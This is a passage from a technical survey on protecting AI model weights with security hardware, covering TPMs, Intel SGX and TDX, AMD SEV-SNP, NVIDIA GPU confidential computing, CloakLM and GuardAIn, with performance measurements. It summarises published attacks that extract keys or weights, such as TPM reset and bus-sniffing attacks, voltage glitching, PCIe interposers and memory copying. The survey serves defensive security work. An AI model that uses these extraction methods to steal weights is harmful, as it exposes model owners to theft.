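Alam and colleagues suggest keeping the master key in a TPM and assume that an attacker cannot extract it. But a TPM is too slow to unlock the weights, so it would have to give the master key to the main processor. A comment on *Preventing AI Misuse*, a forum post that reviews such schemes, raises a more basic objection: the decrypted weights still have to be in memory at some point. Unlocking them for each request shortens the time they spend there but doesn't eliminate it, and it would slow a language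 model down. If each token required another 0.9 seconds of decryption, the model could generate at most about one token per second.

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) makes a newer proposal, in which AI companies distribute large models to customers' own computers under licences tied to one device. The device first proves to the company's licence server that it has genuine security hardware. The server then encrypts the model key so that only that hardware can decrypt it, and the device loads the weights without saving the plaintext to disk. Files copied to another computer don't open.

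This would stop casual sharing. But the proposal treats TPMs, TrustZone, Intel's SGX and Apple's Secure Enclave as interchangeable, and its specification for personal computers requires only a TPM or a Secure Enclave. Neither can run an outside company's model, so the weights would go into the memory of an ordinary program, where a customer with administrator rights could copy them.

### Attacks on the chips themselves

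A customer who can read the weights from memory has no reason to attack the chip. The chip's weaknesses matter when the rest of the system is well protected, because anyone who gets the model key can decrypt the file on another machine.

A separate TPM has to send the key to the main processor over wires on the motherboard. Researchers have read BitLocker keys from these wires with equipment that costs about $10. The TPM standard lets software encrypt this traffic, which stops someone who only listens from reading the key.

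Encrypting the traffic to the TPM does not stop an attack that Werling and colleagues carried out on a laptop and a desktop PC, because the attacker's own software communicates with the TPM. They reset the TPM without restarting the computer, which cleared its registers, and then sent it the measurements of a normal Windows start. The TPM released the disk key to their own operating system. The attack took less than ten minutes with physical access to the machine. Another researcher had found the same weakness in an older generation of TPMs in 2004.

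Werling and colleagues consider a firmware TPM safer because it has no exposed wires. But its security depends on the processor that runs it. *faulTPM* (2023) showed that disturbing the voltage of AMD processors can reveal a secret unique to the chip, and with it everything the firmware TPM protects. Timing measurements have also revealed information about signing keys in both types of TPM, though the makers fixed this with updates.

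The usual remedy is to require a PIN as well. *faulTPM* found that BitLocker with a strong PIN withstands even a fully compromised TPM, because the disk key then also depends on the PIN. A short PIN relies on the TPM to limit the number of guesses. *Hello Again* (2026) describes how an attacker can bypass that limit in Windows Hello, the Windows login system, by exploiting counters meant to prevent anyone from restoring an older state.

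A PIN protects a laptop's owner from a thief, but it does little to protect a model's owner from a customer who might copy the model, because the customer knows the PIN.

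## How does memory encryption protect a model on a server processor?

A security chip can protect a model's key, but the decrypted weights are still stored in ordinary memory. Server processors from Intel and AMD can encrypt that memory while the model is running, so that a cloud operator who controls the hypervisor cannot read the weights.

Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions) encrypts the memory of a single program. Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine and block the hypervisor from accessing it. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine.

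### One block of weights, from cache to memory chip and back

Suppose a virtual machine under TDX has just decrypted the 8 GB version of Llama-3-8B. Processors move data in blocks of 64 bytes, called cache lines, so the model fills 125 million lines. A technical paper by Intel (2026) and the TDX specification from Intel (2025) describe the path of each line:

1. A core writes the decrypted weights to its cache, in plaintext.
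2. When the cache needs the space, the processor sends the line to the memory controller, the circuit that exchanges data with the memory chips.
3. An encryption engine in the controller holds a table of keys. A number in the top bits of the line's address, the KeyID, selects the key of this virtual machine.
4. The engine encrypts the line with AES-XTS, a form of AES that includes the address in the calculation. Identical weights at two addresses therefore give different ciphertexts.
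5. The ciphertext goes to the memory chips. An extra bit marks the line as the property of a protected virtual machine.
6. When a core needs the weights again, the engine checks the bit and decrypts the line on its way back to the cache.

The memory key is separate from the key that decrypts the model file. Under TDX, the hypervisor assigns a KeyID to each virtual machine but never receives the key. According to AMD (2020), its processors generate the key with a hardware random number generator and store it in registers that software cannot read.

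If the hypervisor reads the memory that holds the weights, TDX returns a fixed pattern unrelated to the data. AMD's original design let the hypervisor read the ciphertext, on the grounds that encryption already hid the contents. Chuang, Seto and colleagues note in *TEE.fail* that AMD's newer Zen 5 server processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor. Someone who taps the wires to the memory chips still sees ciphertext on all of these machines.

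Memory encryption does not protect the plaintext in the caches and the cores' registers. Access checks stop other software from reading the plaintext in the caches. The registers need separate protection because the hypervisor can interrupt a virtual machine at any moment, even while a core is multiplying weights. When this happens, TDX saves the registers in protected memory and loads artificial values before the hypervisor takes over. AMD's processors encrypt the saved registers.

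### Which pages belong to whom

SGX places a program in an enclave, a protected part of memory that even the kernel cannot read. The processor checks every access to this memory and blocks software outside the protected region, as well as any enclave that does not own the page. Enclaves are kept separate by these checks rather than by encryption, because all enclaves on a machine share one encryption key. The model's owner has to trust the processor and the code inside the enclave, but not the operating system.

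TDX relies on the TDX Module, a program signed by Intel that runs in its own processor mode. The hypervisor still controls how much memory a virtual machine gets, but it has to call the module to make the change. The module keeps one set of tables that translates the virtual machine's addresses into physical ones, and another that records the owner of each physical page. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, the ownership records take up about 1/256 of the server's memory, or 4 GB on a machine with 1 TB. The model's owner has to trust the processor, the TDX Module and everything inside the virtual machine.

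In SEV-SNP, the processor itself checks the ownership of each 4 KB page of memory, using a table with one entry per page. Each entry records the page's owner, which can be the hypervisor, a particular virtual machine or the AMD Secure Processor, a small security processor on the same chip. Only the owner can write to the page. The entry also records the address at which the virtual machine should find the page.

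A malicious hypervisor might try to secretly swap one of the virtual machine's memory pages for another. AMD prevents this by requiring the virtual machine to validate each page with a special instruction after the hypervisor assigns it. A page that the hypervisor substitutes later has not been validated, so using it causes an error. Here the trusted computing base consists of AMD's chip, the Secure Processor's firmware and the virtual machine's own software.

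None of the three systems can force a hypervisor to run the model, so a cloud operator can always stop it. Stopping it does not give the operator the weights.

### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Memory protection can give three different guarantees. Suppose a program stores the number 3, and the memory chip holds the ciphertext 9c.

Confidentiality means that someone who reads 9c cannot tell that it stands for 3.

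Integrity means that the processor detects a change. Without integrity protection, an attacker who lacks the key can replace 9c with 9d, and the program will accept the decrypted result, perhaps 118, though the attacker cannot choose that value.

Freshness, which the Secure Enclave's memory also provides, prevents the program from accepting old data as current. Suppose the program later replaces the 3 with a 5, which changes the ciphertext from 9c to e1. Without freshness, an attacker could put back 9c and its old tag, and the program would read 3 again.

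Replaying old code is much more dangerous than replaying old weights, which would achieve little because weights don't change while a model is running. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes an attacker who loads a forged enclave and records its encrypted code, then loads the genuine enclave and overwrites part of it with the recording. The processor still reports the identity of the genuine enclave, so a model's owner would send the model key to a program that could write out the weights.

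All three systems use ownership checks to protect the integrity and freshness of memory against malicious software. SEV-SNP blocks the hypervisor from writing to a virtual machine's private pages. TDX lets the hypervisor overwrite a line, but this clears the ownership bit, so the virtual machine gets an error the next time it reads the line. An interposer on the memory wires can bypass these checks because it changes the data after they have taken place. AMD's white paper puts attacks on the memory wires of a running machine out of scope.

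### The counter tree in early SGX

The first version of SGX, which Intel built into PC processors in 2015, gave all three guarantees even against someone with an interposer. Its encryption engine kept a 56-bit counter for each line and increased it with every write. As in SecNPU, the encryption and the tag both depended on the address and the counter, so writing the same data twice gave different ciphertexts.

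The engine kept the counters in ordinary memory and, like the Secure Enclave, protected them with a tree of further checks. Gueron's version works like this:

1. It groups the counters in eights and computes a tag for each group.
2. This tag depends on another counter, one level higher, which increases whenever any of the eight changes.
3. The higher counters also form groups of eight with tags of their own, and so on for several levels.
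4. The top level is in 4 KB of memory inside the processor.

If an attacker restores an old line of memory with its tag and counter, the tag of the counter's group no longer matches. The attacker then has to restore the whole group and the counter above it, and so on up to the top level, which the attacker cannot reach. When the engine finds a mismatch, it blocks all memory traffic until someone restarts the machine, and then it generates new keys. Gueron estimates that guessing a valid tag would take about two million years of automatic restarts.

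The tree required extra reads from memory. To read one line, the engine might have to fetch six: the data, its tag, its counter and three higher levels of the tree. A small cache for counters often cut this to two. The engine slowed the processor by 2.2 to 14 percent on ten inputs to a standard test program, with an average of 5.5 percent. The tree and the tags also took up space, leaving programs 96 MB of the 128 MB protected region.

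An 8 GB language model is more than 80 times the size of the protected region. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* explains that enclaves larger than this region had to swap pages in and out of it. A model such as Llama-3-8B uses all its weights for every token, so the computer would have had to swap in nearly the whole model each time.

### What the server version gave up

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first released by Intel in 2021) explains why Intel dropped the tree. Customers had begun to put whole applications into enclaves, which required much more protected memory. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, so going from 128 MB to 1 TB would have taken five more levels, each of which could add another memory access. With the old layout, tags and counters would also have taken up about 256 GB.

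Server SGX therefore uses AES-XTS, which needs no counters. The only slowdown is a small delay for encryption on each memory access. Chuang and colleagues report that protected memory grew from 512 MB to 1 TB, while *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) reports growth from 128 MB to 512 GB. The figures probably refer to different chips, and some may be for servers with two processors instead of one. Either maximum is enough to hold a large language model such as Llama2-70B, whose 70 billion weights take up 140 GB at two bytes each.

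Without the tree, Intel needed another defence against aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory. If one address is inside the protected region and the other is outside, ordinary software can use the outside one to change an enclave's data, a change the tree would have detected.

Intel's replacement stores one bit for each line of memory, in space normally used for error-correcting codes, to record whether an enclave wrote the line. If ordinary software reads a line that an enclave wrote, it gets a fixed value. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software has overwritten, the processor shuts SGX down. The bit does not help when two addresses inside the protected region lead to the same memory, so trusted firmware looks for such pairs when the server starts. The firmware cannot detect an interposer that starts redirecting addresses after this check.

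Servers often have two processors, and weights in one processor's memory may have to travel to the other. The link between the processors has counter-based encryption with integrity and replay protection, so data is better protected on the link than in the memory chips.

### Why equal ciphertexts reveal equal data

AES-XTS is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext under the same key. The following table shows a program that writes a single secret bit to one address four times. The ciphertexts are invented, and real ones are 16 bytes long.

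| Write | Plaintext | Ciphertext in early SGX | Ciphertext with AES-XTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 4f | a2 |
| Second | 1 | 91 | 5c |
| Third | 0 | d8 | a2 |
| Fourth | 0 | 27 | a2 |

An attacker who records the third column learns nothing about the data, but one who records the fourth column learns that the first, third and fourth values are equal and the second is different. If the attacker also knows that the program always starts with 0, they can read the whole sequence without the key.

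Intel's 2026 paper describes this as building a dictionary. An attacker can build a separate dictionary for each of the four 16-byte blocks in a 64-byte line. According to the paper, AES-XTS works best when an attacker sees each ciphertext only once, as in a cold-boot attack. Programmers can add random data to a block, but this takes up extra memory and helps only if they change the random data with every write.

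A model's weights are a poor target for this method. A block of 16 one-byte weights has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and the program normally writes it once, so the attacker would see a single ciphertext with nothing to compare it to. Cryptographic keys are more vulnerable, because a program that uses a key often handles a few known values in an order that depends on the key. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys this way. The weakness therefore threatens the weights mainly by exposing the keys that protect them.

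### Intel's optional integrity mode

Some Intel server processors offer a stronger mode, which Intel calls cryptographic integrity. The encryption engine computes a tag of 28 or 29 bits (Intel's paper gives both figures) for each line and checks it when the processor reads the line back. The tag depends on the ciphertext, the address, the ownership bit and a secret key. The check detects whether a line has been changed, moved to another address, or replaced with another virtual machine's line.

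The mode also helps against Rowhammer, a software attack that flips bits in memory by accessing neighbouring rows rapidly. The tags cause no extra memory traffic because they are stored in the error-correction memory. But this leaves less room for error-correcting codes, so the server becomes less reliable.

The tag contains no counter, so an attacker with an interposer can still replay an old line with its tag. The encryption also remains deterministic, so the dictionary method works as before. Combining the figures from Johnson and colleagues with those in Intel's 2026 paper gives this comparison for attackers who have physical access:

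| Guarantee | Early SGX | Server SGX and TDX, default mode | Server SGX and TDX, cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Integrity | Yes | No | Partly |
| Freshness | Yes | No | No |

Intel lists all three guarantees as present in every column against an attacker who can use only software. Other accounts sometimes credit SGX with more protection. *SecScale* (2024), which proposes a new design for servers, describes server SGX as having integrity tags and lacking only freshness. This description matches the optional mode, but not the version that Johnson and colleagues describe.

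A company that sends its model to a customer's own server needs the missing guarantees, because the customer can open the machine. A company that rents a server from a cloud provider may not need them if it trusts the provider to guard the building.

### A whole operating system inside the protection

An SGX enclave contains little besides the program itself. This keeps the trusted computing base small but makes large programs hard to run, because they constantly make calls to the operating system to open files or send data. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, avoided rewriting the program by using Gramine, a small layer of software that runs inside the enclave and handles these calls. But Gramine did not fully support every call, and the gaps could slow the program down considerably.

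A confidential virtual machine runs an ordinary copy of Linux with the usual AI software, but the model's owner has to trust all of it, as with a Nitro Enclave. Ordinary Linux also lets administrators log in, so an owner who wants to hide the model from the customer has to prepare the whole system image and remove every way to log in.

The owner also has to protect data that leaves the encrypted memory. The virtual machine communicates with disks and networks through shared pages, which the hypervisor can read. Gramine encrypts an enclave's files automatically, but under TDX the owner has to set up disk encryption, and AMD recommends the same for SEV-SNP. Network traffic needs its own encryption. Weights sent to a GPU also pass through shared pages, unless the GPU has protection that works with the processor's.

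### How fast language models run on processors alone

Chrapek and colleagues ran Meta's Llama2 models on servers with two Intel Xeon processors and no GPU. They compared each protected version with the same model running directly on the machine, without a hypervisor:

| Setup | Slowdown with one processor | Slowdown with two processors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine | 1.8–5.4% | – |
| SGX, with Gramine | 4.8–6.2% | Up to 230% |
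| TDX | 5.5–10.7% | 12.1–23.8% |

A company that rents virtual machines already has the slowdown in the first row. Switching from an ordinary virtual machine to TDX on one processor slowed the model by a further 3.0 to 7.0 percent. Five other models with 6 to 8 billion weights had total slowdowns of 3.1 to 13.1 percent.

The results for two processors are worse because each processor has its own memory and takes longer to reach the other's. Software normally keeps data close to the processor that uses it. SGX presents all the memory as a single pool, so a program may place all its data in one processor's memory, and TDX ignored the researchers' instructions about where to place data. Encryption on the link between the processors adds to the delay. Llama2-70B, which needed both processors, took more than 200 milliseconds per token under TDX. Chrapek and colleagues had set 200 milliseconds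 as the limit for comfortable use because people read about one word in that time. The smaller models stayed well below that limit on one processor.

Most of the slowdown comes from memory traffic, so it shrinks when the processor does more arithmetic for each weight it reads. This happens when the server handles several users' requests together, because it reads the weights once for all of them. With 8-bit weights, TDX's overhead fell from 9–11 percent to 6 percent or less when the server handled 64 requests together.

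The choice of software affected speed much more than the protection did. The fastest option was Intel's extension for PyTorch, a popular AI framework, which uses the processor's special circuits for multiplying matrices. The next-best program took 50 percent longer, and another common one took twice as long. When the researchers switched these circuits off, the time per token for 8-bit models rose by up to 1,700 percent, because Intel's extension had no efficient way to run those models without them.

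Dong and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment*, used one of the same processor models but different software, called Ollama. They measured these speeds in tokens per second:

| DeepSeek-R1 version | TDX | Processor without TDX | Unprotected GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 25.67 | 10.25 | 202.88 |
| 7 billion | 6.42 | 8.53 | 117.02 |
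| 14 billion | 3.44 | 7.13 | 69.14 |

The smallest model appears to run 2.5 times as fast with TDX as without it. This is more likely due to a difference in setup than to TDX, because Dong and Wang ran the unprotected version in a Docker container and the protected one in a virtual machine. They suggest that TDX uses the processor more efficiently, but encryption only adds work. The setups may also have affected the slowdowns for the larger models, so Chrapek and colleagues' measurements are a better guide to how much TDX slows a model.

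The 14-billion-weight model generated 3.44 tokens per second, which is slower than most people read, and the GPU was 20 times as fast. Storing the weights in fewer bits helps. Feng, Dong and Wang report in *Confidential and Efficient Implementation of Lightweight Large Language Models* that small models under TDX ran three times as fast with 4-bit weights as with 16-bit weights, and needed 70 percent less storage.

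A slow processor can still be cheaper than a GPU for a small model with few users. At the cloud prices Chrapek and colleagues used, generating text with Llama2-7B cost up to twice as much on a protected GPU as under TDX when the server handled one request at a time. At 128 simultaneous requests, the costs were equal. The processor lost its advantage sooner with longer prompts, because they require much more arithmetic.

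## How is the protection extended to GPUs, and what does it cost?

Large language models usually run on GPUs, which are much faster than the protected processors from Intel and AMD. To use a GPU, a server sends the weights out of the confidential virtual machine and over PCIe, the connection between a processor and its add-in cards. The weights then stay in the GPU's memory while the model runs. TDX and SEV-SNP alone protect neither the connection nor the GPU's memory.

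An attacker can steal the model at either point. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes two published attacks on unprotected GPUs. In Hermes, the attacker attaches a listening device to the PCIe connection and rebuilds the neural network exactly from the recorded traffic. In TunnelS, the attacker uses a modified driver to copy the GPU's memory while the PCIe connection is mostly idle, without interrupting the model.

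### Three ways to connect an accelerator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three designs for using an accelerator with an encrypted model.

The accelerator can have its own TEE and receive the model key directly. The main processor then only relays ciphertext, as the parent instance does for a Nitro Enclave. The model's owner has to trust the accelerator but nothing else in the server.

When the processor and the accelerator each have a TEE, the processor's TEE decrypts the model file, then re-encrypts the weights with a key it shares with the accelerator. The owner has to trust both TEEs, because a break-in at either one exposes the weights.

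An accelerator without a TEE can also be attached to a protected virtual machine. The hardware or the hypervisor ensures that only this virtual machine can use it. The accelerator must still isolate its memory and turn off its debugging features. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this design is "not airtight", because the weights cross the connection to the accelerator in plaintext. In a server, an attacker can tap that connection. ASGARD uses a similar design on a phone-class chip, where the NPU and the processor are on the same silicon.

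### How weights reach an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA uses two TEEs. It introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and an earlier white paper from NVIDIA describe the process:

1. The hypervisor switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU blocks all access to its memory until it has erased the old contents.
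2. The GPU starts, running only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. A firewall in the GPU stops the main processor and other GPUs from reading its protected memory.
3. The confidential virtual machine loads NVIDIA's driver. The driver and the GPU agree on a session key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method that lets two parties create a shared secret even if others read their messages.
4. The driver requests an attestation from the GPU. The customer's software checks that the signature leads back to NVIDIA and that the firmware is a version it trusts.
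5. The virtual machine obtains the model key and decrypts the weights in its own protected memory.
6. The driver encrypts the weights with the session key and puts them in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the GPU can read.
7. The GPU copies the ciphertext, checks it for changes, decrypts it and stores the weights in its protected memory.

The fourth step matters because a key exchange does not show who is at the other end, so a malicious hypervisor could pretend to be a GPU and receive the weights. The attestation is meant to prevent this, although attackers have found a way to reuse attestations from genuine GPUs. The customer also has to carry out the check. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), the driver accepts no work until the GPU is marked as ready. The attestation software does this after a successful check, but a customer can also do it by hand.

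The bounce buffer is necessary because the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's protected memory. The hypervisor can read the buffer, but the buffer holds only ciphertext. AES-GCM encryption uses a different starting value for every message, so sending the same weights twice produces different ciphertexts. Both sides also count the messages. If an attacker resends message 7 when message 12 is due, the GPU tries to decrypt it as message 12 and the authentication check fails. Weights on the PCIe connection are therefore better protected than weights in the server's main memory, where Intel's encryption is deterministic and does not guarantee that the data is current.

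Confidential mode also disables JTAG, a standard connection for testing and debugging chips, and the GPU's performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. Data centres manage their servers through a separate small controller, which in this mode can read little more than whether the card is healthy. Developers can use a mode that keeps the encryption and turns the counters back on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

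Some information still leaks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of these GPUs, found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but not the data that describes the command queue. The unencrypted data probably reveals something about the GPU's activity, but not the weights. The study also notes that NVIDIA's proprietary components make the system hard for outsiders to analyse. Those components are part of the trusted computing base, along with the processor's TEE and the Linux system in the virtual machine.

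### Links between GPUs

A model too large for one GPU must be split across several, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. The H100 does not encrypt this traffic. Even if a customer assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one confidential virtual machine, someone who taps the links can read the intermediate results and might calculate weights from them.

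Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic, again for up to eight GPUs. Each B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so together they hold

8 × 183 GB = 1,464 GB.

This is enough memory for almost 1.5 trillion one-byte weights, minus the space needed for intermediate results. Confidential mode uses only 0.7 GB per GPU.

The newest generation, Rubin, extends the protection from a single server to a whole rack. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack forms one security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them. StorageReview reports that the rack encrypts the traffic on all these links. NVIDIA lists the system as in full production.

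Jain and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's confidential computing does not encrypt traffic between racks, so the customer must encrypt it. Network cards normally read GPU memory directly, through a feature called GPUDirect RDMA, but according to NVIDIA's release notes this does not work in confidential mode. Data for another server therefore has to pass through the CPUs of both servers, which is slower.

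### Are the weights encrypted in GPU memory?

Sources disagree about whether model weights are encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that they remain encrypted. Jain and colleagues say that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs store them in plaintext and only control who can read them.

NVIDIA's documents support Jain and colleagues, at least for the H100 and B200. The 2025 release notes mention encryption between the GPU and its memory only for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition. For the H100 and B200, they mention only encrypted transfers to and from the virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur likewise describe a GPU that decrypts data on arrival and then processes it. The confusion may come from a sentence in NVIDIA's white papers about the keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories",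 which suggests that both are encrypted.

The products probably differ because their memory is in different places. The RTX PRO 6000 uses separate memory chips outside the GPU, where an attacker could tap the wires. NVIDIA explains that the H100's memory is in the same sealed package as the GPU chip. It has no socket for an interposer, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe tiny connections without destroying them. A cold-boot attack is also difficult because the GPU erases its memory after a reset before allowing access.

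NVIDIA says its design resists "basic" physical attacks, such as an interposer on the PCIe connection, but not "sophisticated" ones, which almost certainly include reading memory inside the GPU package. The design protects well against a dishonest technician, but probably not against the most capable nation-states, which RAND's highest security level is meant to withstand. Because the weights are in plaintext in GPU memory, an attacker who finds a flaw in the GPU's firewall or firmware can also read them immediately.

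### Shuffling the weights in memory

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to make a stolen copy of GPU memory harder to use. AI software normally stores each layer's weights in long unbroken stretches, roughly in the order the model uses them, so an attacker who copies the memory can reassemble the model. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters them across memory in 2 MB pages, and can move the pages again while the model is running. The GPU's page tables record where the pages are, so the program that runs the model does not need to change. CloakLM also fills the idle PCIe connection with meaningless traffic to slow down copying.

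The team tested CloakLM on L40S GPUs, which have no confidential mode. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, CloakLM reduced the share of the model in unbroken stretches of memory from 91.41 to 2.38 percent. An attack based on TunnelS rebuilt up to 11 GB of an unprotected model in about eight hours, but could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time when CloakLM was used. Shuffling took 1.6 to 3 seconds, and the model ran at normal speed afterwards.

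CloakLM is designed to protect against neighbours in the data centre and people who tap the hardware, but it relies on the hypervisor and operating system of the server that runs the model being trustworthy. It therefore does not replace confidential computing for a customer who distrusts the cloud operator. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not impossible.

The contents of each page also remain in plaintext. One page holds about a million two-byte weights in their original order. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, an attacker might be able to match its pages to the public weights, much as ArrowMatch matched disguised columns.

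### How much slower is a protected GPU?

NVIDIA advertises confidential inference at up to 98 percent of normal speed, which is a best case. In the company's own tests with Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion weights, confidential mode reduced the number of tokens per second by 1.0 to 7.5 percent. The average loss was 4.9 percent with prompts of 1,024 tokens and 2.8 percent with prompts of 8,192.

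Two other teams have published measurements this year. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used a machine with one H100, rented from Google Cloud. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, used a server with eight B200s. All three sets of tests used TDX and compared a confidential virtual machine with an ordinary one, so they leave out the overhead of virtualisation itself.

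| Tested by | Model | GPUs | Load | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 10 new requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 5 new requests per second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 1 B200 | 16–64 requests at once | 34.4–38.9% |
| Asad and Grunseid, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 B200 | 1–32 requests at once | Under 1% |
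| Asad and Grunseid, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 4 B200s | 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200s | 32 requests at once | 2.8–3.6% |
| NVIDIA, modified software | Qwen3.5-397B | B300s | 4–256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |

The H100 paper itself gives losses of 17.7 and 21.1 percent, because it divides the difference by the confidential speed. Mistral-7B produced 1,458.65 tokens per second normally and 1,239.26 in confidential mode. Measured against the normal speed, as in the table, the loss is

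(1,458.65 − 1,239.26) ÷ 1,458.65 = 15.0 percent.

The paper also reports that users waited 21.8 to 27.8 percent longer for the first token. For Mistral-7B, protection raised the wait from about 280 seconds to 341 seconds. The server was probably receiving requests faster than it could answer them, so requests spent most of this time in a queue. The increase is therefore a poor guide to the delay on a server with spare capacity.

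A second test shows why an average loss can be misleading. Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests running. At 32 requests, the confidential version of Qwen3-30B-A3B had reached its capacity, but the ordinary version had not. The median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without it. At 40 and 50 requests, where both versions were at capacity, the difference was only 9.7 percent. A company that plans its capacity from tests on a lightly loaded server could therefore run out earlier than expected.

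### Where the time goes

Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. The delays come from communication, and the researchers measured four kinds.

The first is the commands that tell the GPU what to calculate. The main processor sends one for each small program, which GPU programmers call a kernel (it has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system). A command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, which encrypts it. Qwen3.5-9B needed about 185 commands for each round of tokens, so the extra time per round was

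185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds.

A round took 4.5 milliseconds without protection and 6.8 with it. The extra time stays about the same when the server handles more requests in each round, so its share of the total shrinks.

Small transfers back to the processor can reduce performance even more. After each round, the GPU sends the chosen tokens to the processor. Normally it starts the next round while this copy is under way. In confidential mode, the copy has to go through the bounce buffer, and standard software waits for it to finish. With Qwen3-8B, the GPU was busy 57 percent of the time instead of 74 percent, so it also used less electricity.

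Large transfers are slow too, because a single processor core encrypts the data for each GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 GB per second without protection. At these speeds, loading Llama2-70B (140 GB) onto one B200 would take 14 to 40 seconds instead of about 3. The delay matters for a server that often switches between models, but hardly at all for one that runs the same model for weeks.

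When several GPUs share a model, encryption also slows NVLink by 10 to 18 percent. Dividing MiniMax-M2.7 among four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss of speed, and the four GPUs still produced 94 percent as many tokens as the eight. The loss is greatest for short answers, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while they read the prompt. On eight GPUs, it was 14.4 percent for answers of 256 tokens and about 3 percent for answers of 2,048. Training also involves constant exchanges, and it took 11 to 13 percent longer in two tests and 24 percent longer in a third, which used 8-bit numbers.

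### Software changes that recover the speed

Three changes remove most of the delay on a single GPU.

The server can record a sequence of commands as a CUDA graph and send it to the GPU as one command. In a test program with 181 commands per round, confidential mode made each round take 2.41 times as long as without protection when the processor sent the commands separately, but only 1.04 times as long with a CUDA graph. Real AI software usually cannot combine all its commands, so it gains less.

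A separate thread can wait for the chosen tokens while the main program prepares the next round. On one B200, this reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection.

The third change concerns how AI software chooses between several versions of the same calculation, which it does by timing each one and keeping the fastest. Confidential mode restricts the usual timers because precise timings could leak information, so the software may choose a slow version. NVIDIA uses a different clock in the GPU instead, as do Asad and Grunseid.

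These changes may explain much of the difference between the H100 and B200 results. Before the changes, a B200 lost more speed than the H100 did. Wang and colleagues did not measure where their delays arose, so it is unclear how much the H100 would gain from the same changes. Asad and Grunseid found that common AI software did not yet include the separate thread by default, so a company that tests confidential mode with standard software may conclude that the hardware is slow when most of the delay is avoidable.

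Software cannot remove the overhead of NVLink encryption. For PCIe, a newer standard called TDISP lets a GPU read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly while hardware encrypts the connection, which would make the bounce buffer unnecessary. Blackwell GPUs support TDISP when paired with a compatible processor, but TDISP was not yet available on the server that Asad and Grunseid tested.

### GuardAIn: trusting only the accelerator

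Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, in *GUARDAIN*, propose a design for Huawei's Ascend 910A, a data-centre NPU with 32 GB of memory. The NPU has the only TEE, so a flaw in TDX or SEV-SNP would not expose the model. The team changed the NPU's firmware and software but not its hardware. The model runs as follows:

1. The model's owner and the user each agree on a separate key with the NPU, which identifies itself and its firmware.
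2. The main processor copies the encrypted model and the user's encrypted input into the NPU's memory.
3. The NPU removes the main processor's access to that memory.
4. It checks that the programs it is about to run are the ones the owner approved, in the right order.
5. It decrypts the model and the input, and runs the model.
6. It encrypts the answer with the user's key and only then lets the main processor read it.

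The third step has to come before the fifth, as in TZ-LLM, or the main processor could read the plaintext. The fourth step prevents a malicious server from adding a job that copies some of the weights into the answer, where a dishonest user could decrypt them. The NPU also will not place the answer in memory that the model already occupies.

The protection slowed Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights by less than 0.1 percent. GPT-Neo, which has only 125 million weights, took 16 percent longer with an input of 50 tokens but only 0.91 percent longer with 2,000. The slowdown is probably so small because the NPU receives its whole list of jobs in advance. Once the model is loaded, only the inputs and answers need encryption. These tests ran one request at a time, so the results are not directly comparable with those for NVIDIA's GPUs.

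Loading takes longer. For Llama-2-7B, the NPU took about 7 seconds to remove the main processor's access because it worked in 4 KB pages. With 1 GB pages, this would take well under a millisecond. The NPU also has to decrypt the weights, which it does at up to 6.1 GB per second.

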